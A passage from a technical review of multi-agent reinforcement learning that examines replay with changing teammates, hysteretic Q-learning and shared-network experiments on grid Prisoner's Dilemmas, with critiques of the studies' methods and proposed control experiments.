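With a shared network, the stored rewards are just as old, and in this game neither hunter has a teammate who switches to the stag first. If both hunters act through one unlabelled network, old failures keep them both on hares. Each then goes for the stag only 5% of the time, so the stag earns little in the new data too. If the stag's estimated value ever passed 0.6, both would switch at once and the stag would be worth 0.95. Separate learners can switch one after the other, because once B goes for the stag more often, A can learn that it is worth hunting.

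The simplest remedy is to switch replay off, as Foerster and colleagues did for the prisoners' riddle in 2016, reporting that this was essential for good performance. The drawbacks are that each experience trains the network only once and successive batches are very similar.

### Correcting or dating old experience

A year later, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to keep the replay buffer. They tested these on two battles in the original StarCraft, three marines against three and five against five, with the game's built-in program controlling the enemy. Each marine was a separate agent with a limited view, and the team shared a reward for damaging and defeating the enemy. To do well, the marines had to coordinate their positions and concentrate their fire.

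Their first method weights each stored transition by how likely the teammates would be to act the same way now. For agent $i$, let $t_k$ be the time when the buffer received sample $k$, and $t$ the present. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k \frac{\pi^{\,t}_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi^{\,t_k}_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)}\,\big(y_k - Q_\theta(s,a_i)\big)^2$$

The buffer must store the denominator along with the transition. In the hunting example, an old stag hunt that B joined gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and one that B did not join gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The weighted average of the old data is then 0.8, the stag's present value.

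This correction is exact only when the agents observe the whole state. Under partial observation, the teammates' actions depend on histories that the formula leaves out. The weights can also become extreme, because each one is the product of the teammates' ratios. Four teammates with a ratio of 8 each would give one transition a weight of 4,096.

Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which includes the study, describes how the experiments controlled the size of the weights. With $n$ agents, the algorithm raised each weight to the power $1/(n-1)$, limited it to between 0.01 and 2, and divided it by a running average. Such limits bring back some of the original error. If we cap B's weight of 8 at 2, the old stag hunts average 0.5 instead of 0.8, and A goes back to hunting hares.

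The second method leaves the old data unchanged and gives the network its age as an input. In principle, an agent's action values would stop shifting if the network's input included the teammates' policies. But the teammates' network weights are far too large an input, and opponent modelling, which infers a policy from behaviour, is a separate learning problem. The buffer contains only samples from the policies that the team went through during training, so the input only has to show where in that sequence a sample belongs. Foerster and colleagues added a "fingerprint" of two numbers to each observation, the training iteration and the exploration rate $\varepsilon$. With this input, A's network can learn that the stag was worth 0.1 early on and is worth 0.8 now, and A acts on the current value. Weng and Lee have since tried adding exploration signals to the state in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

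Neither text specifies whether the marines shared a network, but they probably did. The architecture came from the 2016 riddle study, which tested both shared and separate networks. Foerster writes that agents in cooperative settings commonly share weights, and presents the replay methods as part of centralised training. Each batch also contained $30/n$ episodes for $n$ marines, which gives 30 individual histories whether there are three marines or five. That would be a natural choice if one network trained on everyone's data. The experiments did not compare shared with separate networks.

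### What the fingerprint added

The experiments ran for 2,500 episodes, with $\varepsilon$ falling from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. Foerster compared feedforward networks, which see only the current observation, with recurrent ones.

Learners without replay did poorly in both battles and with both kinds of network. Ordinary replay did better every time, despite its outdated samples. This differs from the riddle result and suggests that stale data can be a smaller problem than too little variety. Without replay, the networks overfitted to the few situations that a nearly greedy team visits, and their value estimates for other situations became unreliable.

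The fingerprint greatly improved the feedforward networks, while importance weighting helped them only slightly. Combining the two brought no further benefit. As $\varepsilon$ fell, most of the importance weights shrank to about $\varepsilon$ or less, so only a few stored experiences had much influence. The fingerprint keeps all the old data useful because the network can learn what early and late episodes have in common.

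With recurrent networks, neither method helped in the three-marine battle, but the fingerprint still clearly helped in the five-marine battle. The recurrent networks could often infer an episode's age from the marines' behaviour, since marines that wander at random must come from early in training. To check this, Foerster fitted a linear model that predicted $\varepsilon$ from the network's internal state halfway through an episode. Its predictions were reasonably accurate even for networks trained without a fingerprint.

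In another version of the 2017 experiments, with only 600 training episodes, adding the simple fingerprint (a scaled episode number and $\varepsilon$) made training unstable, while a different fingerprint recovered part of the lost performance. This version used recurrent networks trained on stretches of ten steps, which hides much of the episode's history. The simple fingerprint may therefore not work under every training schedule. The whole comparison is also old, and covers only small networks on two battles between identical units.

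### Learning less from failures

Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, dealt with changing teammates by altering the update itself. Their agents had separate recurrent Q-networks. When a cooperative action fails, the cause is often a teammate who was exploring, so the agent should not lower its estimate too quickly. Hysteretic Q-learning, a method from 2007, therefore uses two learning rates:

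$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ Q + \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases} \qquad 0 < \beta < \alpha$$

If a gamble pays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, slow averaging with these rates settles at

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (\beta/\alpha)(1-p)}$$

For A's mixed buffer, $p$ is 0.45. With $\beta/\alpha = 0.3$, the stag's estimated value becomes 0.73, and A goes for the stag. But the rule gives every failure the same reduced weight, whatever its cause. If B will never join more than 40% of the time, A estimates the stag's value at 0.69 and keeps choosing it over the hare, although the stag is worth only 0.4. Omidshafiei and colleagues likewise found that their agents' predicted returns were higher than their actual returns.

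They also changed how the agents sample from their buffers. Suppose two agents earn a reward when both play $a_1$ or both play $a_2$. If each draws its own random samples, one may train mostly on successes with $a_1$ and the other on successes with $a_2$, and their choices then don't match. In "concurrent" replay, all agents draw the same episodes and time steps, which only requires them to agree on a random seed before training starts. Full sharing without an ID removes this mismatch, because agents with the same history have the same values and so make the same greedy choice.

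In the tests, agents moved around a grid whose edges wrap around and earned a reward of 1 only if they caught their moving targets at the same moment. With two agents, one target and an 8 by 8 grid, the hysteretic learner scored 0.76 ± 0.11 and an ordinary recurrent Q-learner 0.05 ± 0.16. In a harder version, each agent had its own target but didn't know which one, and the targets disappeared from view 30% of the time. There the ordinary learner became unstable on a 5 by 5 grid and learned nothing on larger ones, while the hysteretic learner did well on all sizes. On a 6 by 6 grid, values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.6 worked, where 1 means no damping. The experiments varied the damping but not the sampling, so they don't show how much concurrent replay contributed.

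Omidshafiei and colleagues also gave the ordinary learner a shared network, but its performance did not improve. If sharing greatly reduced the non-stationarity that made this learner fail, it should have helped at least a little. The evidence is limited because they tested this on one family of tasks and did not try a shared network with hysteretic updates. Still, damping negative updates clearly helped more on these tasks than sharing weights did. Hysteretic recurrent Q-networks with concurrent replay stayed in use for some time, and *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) presents them as a representative way to train agents separately.

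### Drift on a crowded grid

None of these studies measured how much each agent's environment changed. Azusa Yamaguchi tried to do so in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025). The agents in that paper share one labelled Double DQN and its replay buffer, but Yamaguchi calls them independent because each acts on its own.

The agents move on a square grid towards a single goal. Each agent receives a reward of −0.005 per step and 1 for reaching the goal. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size, from 8 to 32 cells per side, and share of occupied cells, from about 3% to 50%. Each combination had 50 runs of up to 1,500 episodes. A trial counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

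The quantity of interest is the drift in $P_i$, the transition function that agent $i$ experiences, as its teammates change their policies. Yamaguchi did not compute it directly. The study uses the variance of the temporal-difference error within an episode as a stand-in, and turns this variance $v$ into a stability index:

$$S = 1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the highest variance among all the combinations, so the least stable one scores 0. Plotting $S$ and the success rate for each combination gives a map with three regimes. On small, sparse grids, the agents coordinate and learning is stable. In a second, fragile regime, coordination repeatedly forms and collapses. On large or crowded grids, the agents jam or move in a disordered way.

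Yamaguchi drew the boundaries by measuring each combination's distance from a reference point, defined by the 60th percentiles of the success rate and of $S$. Combinations within about 0.4 of that point count as fragile. The boundaries therefore depend on which grids are in the sample, and they would shift in a study with more large grids.

In the coordinated regime, the agents also arrived at nearly the same time, and no combination with widely spread arrivals had a high rate of agents reaching the goal together. Yamaguchi concludes that coordination requires synchronised timing. Part of this link may come from the task itself, since an episode succeeds only if all the agents are at the goal before time runs out.

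Larger and denser grids also have more agents, which changes the training as well as the crowding. The table shows five of the combinations. Its three middle columns are calculated from the published settings, assuming that every agent adds one transition to the buffer at each time step.

| Grid | Agents | Time steps the buffer covers | Full-length episodes it covers | Samples per agent in a batch | Reported behaviour |
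|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 50,000 | 781 | 32 | Stable coordination |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 6,250 | 49 | 4 | Quick convergence to coordination |
| 24 × 24 | 18 | 5,556 | 29 | 3.6 | Coordination forms and collapses |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 694 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Jammed |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 391 | 1.5 | 0.25 | Jammed |

The buffer holds hundreds of episodes with two agents but little more than one with 256. The largest teams therefore failed with the freshest data, so stale replay is unlikely to be the cause. Their data may instead have had too little variety, as it did for the marines trained without replay. The 16-agent and 18-agent teams have similar buffers but behave differently, which fits Yamaguchi's view that grid size itself matters.

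The variance of temporal-difference errors is an imperfect stand-in for drift, because these errors also vary when rewards are rare or the network hasn't learned the values yet. Suppose a network predicts everything correctly except the arrival at the goal, where its error is 0.7. If one transition in 20 is an arrival for one team and one in 1,000 is for another, the variances are about 0.023 and 0.0005. The second team looks nearly 50 times more stable, although no teammate on either team has changed its policy. Agents that rarely reach the goal can therefore appear free of drift only because almost every reward they get is −0.005.

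The study's own results show signs of this. According to the main text, stability falls steadily as the grid grows. In the appendix, however, the error variance was larger on the two smaller grid sizes. On the larger ones it was small and often flat, especially where the agents jammed. Yamaguchi attributes the jamming to noisy gradients, which replace drift as the main source of instability at high densities.

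### Removing the agent IDs

Yamaguchi then trained the same network without agent IDs on the two smaller grid sizes, with 25 runs per combination. The three regimes disappeared. The error variance peaked early, then stayed low with small fluctuations, and the success rate no longer depended on how crowded the grid was. Yamaguchi concludes that removing the IDs eliminated drift, and that small differences between agents cause it.

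This conclusion depends on a change in the definition of drift. The main text defines drift as the change in one agent's transition function over time, while the appendix on the ablation defines it as the difference between one agent's transition function and the average over all agents. Without IDs, all agents follow the same policy, so the second quantity is about zero, but the first need not be. In the XOR game with a shared Q-table, for example, both agents always face the same situation, so there is no drift by the second definition. Yet the value of each action changes sharply for both agents whenever the table's preferred action flips.

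The ablation also can't show whether sharing reduces non-stationarity, because it only compares full sharing with and without an agent ID, and the study includes no separate networks. Since the grid's rules are known, one could test this directly by saving shared and separate networks at regular intervals and comparing how much the teammates' action probabilities change in a fixed set of situations.

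The IDs may also have contributed to the effect of crowding, since each extra agent adds an ID input to the network and leaves fewer samples for every other ID. With 128 agents on the 16 by 16 grid, the IDs alone account for 16,384 first-layer weights, and a batch of 64 contains on average half a sample per agent. Removing the IDs eliminates both problems, which could be one reason the success rate stopped depending on density.

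Lower variance did not bring better coordination. The labelled agents coordinated on small, sparse grids, but the unlabelled ones failed even there. Yamaguchi compares their behaviour to the jammed regime but gives a different cause. Without IDs, the gradients were often several times larger and varied more in size. Yamaguchi proposes that identical agents all push the network in the same direction, so small disturbances add up instead of averaging out.

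## Nine hundred agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma through one network

In an experiment published in January 2026, Weng and Lee tested full sharing in a mixed-motive game. Nine hundred agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, and all learned through one small Q-network. When the agents explored more during training, they cooperated less afterwards. Weng and Lee attribute this decline to the shared network. They documented it carefully, but they did not run the experiment that would show whether sharing causes it.

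### The experiment

The agents occupy a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours. At every step, an agent either cooperates with all four or defects against all four, and its reward is the average of the four payoffs. Weng and Lee set the payoff parameters $D_g$ and $D_r$ to the same number $D$, so a defector that meets a cooperator gets $1+D$ and the cooperator gets $-D$. The experiments cover values of $D$ from 0.10 to 0.40.

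Each agent observes five bits: its own last action and those of its four neighbours. The input includes no agent ID or information about time. A Double DQN with one hidden layer of 96 units uses these bits to estimate the values of cooperating and defecting. All agents store their transitions in one replay buffer with room for 90,000, and the network trains on batches of 256. Each training target combines the rewards from the next five steps with the network's estimate of the value of later rewards. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value.

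All the agents explore by softmax with a shared temperature, which falls linearly over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switch learning off, fix the temperature at 0.10 and record the fraction of cooperative actions over another 5,000 steps. They run every setting with 30 random seeds.

They measure exploration strength by $B$, the average temperature over the first half of this cooling period. If the period lasts $H$ steps and $\tau_i$ is the temperature at step $i$, then

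$$B = \frac{2}{H}\,\big(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_{H/2}\big)$$

For a linear schedule, $B$ is about three quarters of the starting temperature plus one quarter of the final one. A higher $B$ therefore means a hotter start but less time for learning at low temperatures. If the final temperature is 0.1, a run that starts at 0.3 has $B = 0.25$ and spends the last half of training below 0.2. A run that starts at 1 has $B = 0.775$ and spends only the last 11% there.

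### Less cooperation after more exploration

Cooperation fell smoothly as either $B$ or $D$ rose. With little exploration, it stayed high even when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. At $D = 0.25$, it stayed relatively high until $B$ reached about 0.2, then declined. For each $B$, Weng and Lee also calculated a collapse threshold, the largest $D$ at which the agents cooperated more than 55% of the time. This threshold fell steadily as exploration increased.

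The decline looked much the same with 1,600 and 2,500 agents. Weng and Lee also varied the width of the network, the size of the buffer, the discount factor, the loss function and the optimiser. Wider networks and larger buffers both raised cooperation when exploration was weak, but none of the changes prevented the decline at high $B$.

They then examined the trained networks. At $D = 0.25$, the average absolute action-value gap shrank towards zero as $B$ rose. The action values stayed bounded, so the training had not diverged. Weng and Lee also projected the hidden layer's activity onto two dimensions and coloured each point by the agent's action. Cooperation and defection occupied partly separate areas at low $B$, but at high $B$ the points were more diffuse and the cooperative areas were smaller.

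In another experiment, they added information about training to the network's input. The table shows how cooperation then changed as $B$ rose.

| Added to the five bits | Cooperation as $B$ rises |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Falls steadily |
| Temperature | Modestly higher at first, but below the original design at high $B$ |
| Training progress | Much higher in a narrow middle range, then falls sharply |
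| Both | Stable, with a slight rise |

### The case against the shared network

Weng and Lee call the collapse a representational failure. They argue that exploration noise from all the agents gives the network conflicting signals, which it has to represent with a fixed capacity. Missing information makes this worse, because the same five bits can mean different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but be a coincidence among defectors later.

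For their main comparison, Weng and Lee divide the 900 agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, which is a form of partial sharing. The grouped agents' collapse threshold also fell at first as $B$ rose, but it then levelled off and partly recovered. They conclude that partial sharing limits the damage from exploration.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that the failure disappears when parameter sharing is removed, but the paper reports no runs with 900 separate networks or with Q-tables. It also doesn't measure whether the agents' gradients conflict. The evidence that sharing causes the failure therefore comes only from the ten groups, the added inputs and the pictures of the hidden layer, each of which could be explained another way.

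### Why exploration favours defection anyway

The following calculations are original and use Weng and Lee's published settings. If $m$ of an agent's four neighbours cooperate, its reward is

$$r = (1+D)\,\frac{m}{4} - D\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent itself cooperates and 0 if it defects. Cooperating always costs exactly $D$ in the current step, whatever the neighbours do. Each cooperating neighbour is worth $(1+D)/4$. An agent can therefore gain from cooperating only if this makes its neighbours cooperate more in the future. At $D = 0.25$, one act of cooperation has to bring about at least 0.8 additional acts by the neighbours, after discounting.

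Suppose that when an agent cooperates, each neighbour becomes more likely to cooperate in the next step, by an amount $\delta$. Counting only that step, cooperation pays if

$$\gamma\,(1+D)\,\delta > D$$

If the extra cooperation spreads and comes back to the agent, a somewhat smaller $\delta$ is enough. The neighbours also choose by softmax, so their response depends on the temperature. The last two columns of the table show the minimum change needed in a neighbour's action-value gap when it sees this agent cooperate rather than defect.

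| $D$ | Required $\delta$ | Change in the gap at $\tau = 0.1$ | Change in the gap at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 1.19 |

At a high temperature, neighbours hardly respond to what they have seen unless the values of their two actions differ a great deal. In the extreme case, they cooperate half the time whatever they observe. Cooperating is then worth exactly $D$ less than defecting for all 32 possible observations, so an agent that learns to defect in such a population has learned the correct values.

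Cooperation may not return when the temperature later falls. If most agents now defect whatever they observe, an agent that tries cooperating loses $D$ and gets nothing back. A high starting temperature can therefore lead the population into defection, and cooling then keeps it there. This would also explain why changing the discount factor did not help at high $B$, since valuing future rewards more makes no difference if cooperating brings none. The argument does not require shared weights, so 900 separate learners would have the same reason to defect.

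Weng and Lee describe full cooperation as stable, and without exploration it can be. Suppose each agent cooperates only if it and all its neighbours cooperated in the previous step. An agent that defects gains $D$ once and then loses all future cooperation, which leaves it worse off. But an accidental defection also ends cooperation, spreading by one cell per step and reaching the entire grid within 30 steps. If each of the 900 agents defects by accident 1% of the time, there is an average of nine accidents per step. A more tolerant rule, under which agents ignore a single defecting neighbour, would survive isolated accidents, but it would also let one agent defect forever without losing its neighbours' cooperation. Cooperation on this grid needs a rule between these two, and exploration makes that rule harder to learn and maintain.

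### Capacity and old data

The decline is unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. Five bits have 32 combinations, so with two actions the whole Q-function is 64 values, or 20 if only the number of cooperating neighbours matters. A network with one hidden layer needs only 31 hidden units to reproduce any 64 values exactly, and Weng and Lee's has 96. They also tried wider networks, which did not prevent the decline.

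Full sharing does limit the agents in another way, because two agents that observe the same five bits must have the same action values, even if one is surrounded by long-standing cooperators and the other by defectors. Separate learners could treat these situations differently. Making the shared network larger would not remove the limit, since both agents would still give it the same input.

The small number of inputs also affects the pictures of the hidden layer. A trained network produces one pattern of hidden activity for each input, so the 900 agents can produce at most 32 different patterns. The softmax policy can choose either action after any of them, so the same pattern may appear as both cooperation and defection. A more diffuse picture at high $B$ could mean that the actions had become more random or that the agents visited more of the 32 inputs, so it is weak evidence that the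 network had become worse at telling situations apart.

Outdated experience, which Weng and Lee mention as an added complication, is not a convincing cause either. With 900 agents each adding a transition at every step, the buffer covers only the last 100 steps, about 0.1% of training, and the temperature hardly changes in that time. With 2,500 agents the same buffer would cover 36 steps, but cooperation declined in the same way. Larger buffers hold older data, yet they raised cooperation at low $B$.

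Too little training at low temperatures is a more serious possibility. The target network is updated every 2,000 steps, and each update extends the learned values to rewards about five steps further ahead. In the example with $B = 0.775$, the agents spend about 10,600 steps below a temperature of 0.2, enough for five updates, or roughly 25 steps ahead. With $B = 0.25$, they have time for 23 updates. The benefits of cooperation lie in the future, so the hotter runs may have had too little time to learn them. Weng and Lee say that insufficient training was not the cause, and the values may have settled by the end. But because their schedules change the early temperature and the length of the cool phase together, the effect of $B$ could come from either.

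### What the added inputs can show

Weng and Lee treat the success of the added inputs as causal evidence that missing information contributes to the collapse. That is reasonable, but separate networks given the same five bits would lack the same information, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing causes the problem.

It is also unclear why the inputs help. Temperature and training progress resemble the fingerprints that Foerster and colleagues used to mark the age of replayed data, but everything in this buffer is nearly the same age, so the inputs can't do much to separate old experience from new. They are also almost redundant, because the temperature falls linearly over exactly the training period, and progress within a run can therefore be read from temperature alone. Yet using both inputs worked much better than using only temperature.

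The evaluation may be part of the reason, because it fixes the temperature at 0.10, which may differ from the value at the end of training. A network that receives only the temperature could then respond as it would have earlier in training, or have to respond to a value it has never seen. The progress signal would correct this. The extra inputs may also let the network adopt new behaviour late in training without first unlearning what it learned when the temperature was high. Weng and Lee's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

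With both signals, cooperation did not decline as $B$ rose, although all 900 agents still used one network. If this result holds, sharing alone is not enough to cause the collapse. They also understate this result in their discussion, where they write that collapse persists at high exploration despite such measures and that no amount of added information can overcome the limit of a shared network.

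What agents observe can matter just as much when they don't share anything. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied two agents with separate Q-tables and the same form of payoffs. Cooperation was unstable even at small values of $D$ when each agent saw only its opponent's last action. When each saw only its own last action, mutual cooperation was stable up to about $D = 0.22$. Between about 0.22 and 0.32, the agents ended up in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on how they started.

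### Small gaps and a noisy test

Weng and Lee interpret the shrinking action-value gap as part of the collapse into defection. But under softmax exploration, an agent with a gap of zero cooperates half the time. The table lists cooperation rates, calculated from the softmax formula, for cases where defection has the higher value.

| Lead of defection | Cooperation at $\tau = 0.10$ | Cooperation at $\tau = 1$ |
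|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 49% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 44% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 40% |

If their neighbours always defect or choose at random, agents that have learned the correct values should value defection above cooperation by $D$, which is 0.25 in this experiment. A gap near zero therefore fits neither case. It could mean that the neighbours respond just enough to offset what an agent loses by cooperating, or that the network has not learned the values properly. In both cases the agents would be close to indifferent, and cooperation would be near 50%. The collapse threshold of 55% is only slightly above that, so crossing it does not show that the agents have turned to defection.

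In an appendix, Weng and Lee repeat the test with exploration supposedly switched off and find the same decline. They say the agents acted greedily because the temperature was set to 1, but a softmax policy is far from greedy at that temperature, so the check as described doesn't test greedy behaviour. Even with defection valued 0.25 higher than cooperation, the agents would still cooperate 44% of the time, whereas the paper reports that cooperation fell to low values. Perhaps the code did choose the action with the highest value and the paper describes the setting wrongly. If so, the check is useful because it shows that the sign of the gap changed, not just its size.

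### Ten networks instead of one

The grouped agents cooperated much less than the fully shared ones, so Weng and Lee define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups and below 55% for the single network. They argue that the different criteria don't matter because they compare only the trends. But even within one system, the boundary at which cooperation falls to 15% can have a different shape from the boundary at 55%, so a difference in trend between the two designs may come from the criteria alone.

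Another problem with the 15% criterion is that the grouped agents' threshold could reflect little more than random choices during the test. At the evaluation temperature of 0.10, agents that have learned nothing about reciprocity and value defection exactly $D$ more than cooperation in every situation still cooperate 27% of the time when $D = 0.10$ and 8% when $D = 0.25$. Their cooperation rate falls to 15% at about $D = 0.17$, well inside the tested range.

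This could also produce the partial recovery at high $B$. Strong exploration left the shared network with smaller gaps between action values. If it did the same to the grouped networks, their agents would choose more randomly. If defection's value exceeded cooperation's by only half of $D$, cooperation would stay above 15% until $D = 0.35$. The threshold would rise even though the agents had learned less. Weng and Lee report the gaps only for the shared network, so this explanation remains untested.

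Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that sharing a network helps agents cooperate on this grid. That would make sense, because cooperation depends on neighbours responding to one another. With one network, every neighbour uses a reciprocal rule as soon as the network has learned it. With ten random groups, a neighbour has only a 10% chance of being in the same group, and about two thirds of agents have no neighbour from their own group, so the ten networks have to learn to respond to one another. Each grouped network may also have received less data, which could have slowed its learning.

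### Separate learners in similar games

The closest published substitute for the missing control is *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which gives each agent its own Q-table. The study places 2,500 agents on a 50 by 50 grid with wrapped edges. The payoffs have the same form as Weng and Lee's, with $D = 0.1$, and agents also receive the average payoff over their neighbours. Each agent observes only how many of its neighbours cooperated, picks a random action 1% of the time, and learns for two million rounds.

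Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours, where agents cooperated for about six steps in a row and then defected for about 15. This implies that roughly 30% of their actions were cooperative. With three or four neighbours, the values averaged over all agents were higher for defection in every state, although some agents preferred to cooperate. When Ku and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.7 or less, cooperation became negligible for any number of neighbours. This agrees with the calculation above, in which cooperation depends entirely on future rewards.

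So separate learners can cooperate very little even with weak exploration and the mildest payoffs in Weng and Lee's range. At low exploration, the shared network produced more cooperation. The comparison is loose, because Ku and colleagues used a lower discount factor of 0.9, a different kind of exploration and tables instead of networks. They also did not vary exploration, so we can't tell from their results whether cooperation among separate learners would decline with $B$ in the same way. Another lattice study, *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that Q-learners settled into a mixture of cooperation and defection, and that some cooperation persisted even when the temptation to defect was high.

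*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) had already found that exploration can harm cooperation between two separate learners. It used tabular Q-learners with softmax exploration. Two learners with no memory of earlier rounds cooperated almost 80% of the time at low temperatures, but cooperation dropped suddenly above a certain temperature. The drop was weaker for learners that remembered the previous round. When one of these learners played against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move, cooperation rose with temperature and reached almost 100%. Exploration helped the learner discover that tit-for-tat rewards cooperation. When both players were learning, exploration also made each less predictable to the other, and the overall effect was harmful.

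Weng and Lee argue that regular collapse thresholds point to a flaw in the architecture, but separate learners have regular thresholds too. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) describes a boundary between cooperation and defection for pairs of tabular Q-learners, and the boundary's position depends on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), Meylahn and Schafer derive a boundary from the expected learning dynamics and find that it strongly predicts when such learners avoid ending up mostly in defection. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that Q-learners trained by self-play also cooperate more often with less exploration and smaller learning steps.

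Exploration can also help learners cooperate. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection damages the environment, and both earn nothing while it is degraded. With weak exploration, the agents reached cooperation from only about half of the starting policies. From the others, they could remain stuck near defection, and more exploration can free them. On Weng and Lee's grid, defection does not damage a shared environment, and a defector surrounded by cooperators keeps earning $1+D$ until they respond.

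### Random and small-world networks

Weng and Lee also replaced the grid with other networks of 900 agents, each with an average of four neighbours, and kept $D$ at 0.25. Cooperation followed almost the same curve as on the grid in a random network where every agent had exactly four neighbours, and in a network divided into modules. Only a small-world network, which combines mostly local links with some long-range ones, had low cooperation at every level of exploration. Weng and Lee write in their overview that random topologies eliminate cooperation, but their detailed results for the random network contradict this.

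They attribute the small-world result to long-range links, which mix the population quickly and disrupt local coordination under a shared value function. But the random network also mixes quickly. Two agents are on average 15 steps apart on the grid and only about six in a random network of this size and degree. If rapid mixing were enough to prevent cooperation, cooperation should have failed on the random network too.

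A similar effect occurs without a shared network. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents, each with its own deep Q-network. Each agent played one randomly chosen neighbour at a time and saw that neighbour's last action. Rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0 gives Weng and Lee's game with $D = 0.25$.

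On small-world graphs, Son and colleagues found more mutual defection when they rewired more links at random. Mutual defection occurred in less than 60% of rounds on graphs with an average distance of more than 3.5 between agents, and in more than 90% on some graphs with an average distance of less than 3. The agents discarded their data after each update, so old experience from a replay buffer can't explain the increase. Son and colleagues propose that defection spreads through the population faster when paths are short.

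They also found that denser networks led to more defection, and they argue that agents with many neighbours meet the same strategy less often, which weakens the incentive to reciprocate. The number of neighbours may also matter in small-world networks, where random rewiring usually gives some agents more than four neighbours and others fewer, even though the average stays at four. On the grid and in the random network, every agent had exactly four. The input to Weng and Lee's Q-network has room for exactly four neighbours, so uneven numbers could cause it additional problems. A small-world network in which every agent keeps four neighbours would test whether uneven numbers matter.

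### Runs that would settle the cause

Weng and Lee found that a DQN shared by 900 agents learns to cooperate less when exploration during training is stronger, and this finding holds across many settings. Their results also show that adding both temperature and training progress to the input can prevent most of the decline. The evidence does not establish that sharing the network causes the decline, and the very low cooperation among the grouped agents gives some reason to doubt that it does.

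A decisive experiment would vary the sharing and the type of learner separately, with the same payoffs, temperatures and five-bit observations.

| | One for all 900 agents | One for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Table with 64 values | Pooled experience without a neural network | Learners that share nothing |
| Network with 96 hidden units | Weng and Lee's design | Neural networks without sharing |

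If cooperation falls with $B$ in all four designs, exploration among simultaneous learners is enough to explain it. If it falls in both shared designs but in neither separate one, the cause is sharing rather than the neural representation. Weng and Lee's explanation predicts a decline mainly in the shared network. The tables would take little compute to run, since 900 of them hold only 57,600 values, less than a tenth of the number of weights in 900 separate networks.

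A comparison of separate and shared learners would need to control for the amount of experience. A single agent collects 95,000 transitions during training, while a shared learner can draw on 85.5 million, so separate learners might cooperate less simply because they have less experience. One could train them for longer, or give each separate network access to everyone's transitions, as Christianos and colleagues did with SEAC. Sharing transitions is legitimate here because the grid is symmetric.

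All designs should use the same criterion for collapse and a truly greedy evaluation alongside the softmax one. Keeping the temperature low for a long time after each hot start would also help. If cooperation then recovered, the agents had needed more training at low temperatures. If it didn't, one could start a fresh population at the same low temperature with a network that already cooperates. If that population kept cooperating while the other kept defecting, the hot start would have trapped the agents in defection that the network itself did not make inevitable.

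## Two-player social dilemmas with shared and separate learners

On Weng and Lee's grid, 900 agents shared one network, but each received its own payoff. The effect of combining a shared network with individual payoffs is easier to see in two-player games. Most games in this section are social dilemmas, mixed-motive games where everyone does better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, yet each player has some reason to defect.

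### Shared weights and shared rewards

Players that share weights have the same policy, but in general this doesn't make them look after each other's interests. Sharing weights is easy to confuse with sharing rewards, which does give the players the same goal.

Take a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with $D_g = D_r = D$. If a player cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, the player's expected payoff is

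$$u(p,q) = (1+D)\,q - D\,p$$

Under full sharing $q = p$, so each player earns $p$, and the best shared policy is to always cooperate. Training on individual rewards instead makes the shared policy defect more often with each update. A policy-gradient step differentiates each player's payoff with respect to its own policy while holding the partner's fixed, which gives $\partial u/\partial p = -D$. Both players add this same negative term to the summed gradient.

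Q-learning also ignores that changing the weights changes the partner. Its update treats the partner's action as part of the environment, even though the partner is a copy. As on the grid, defecting is worth $D$ more in the current round, whatever the partner does.

If both players receive the sum of the two payoffs, the expected reward becomes $p + q$, and cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting. None of these numbers depends on whether the players share a network.

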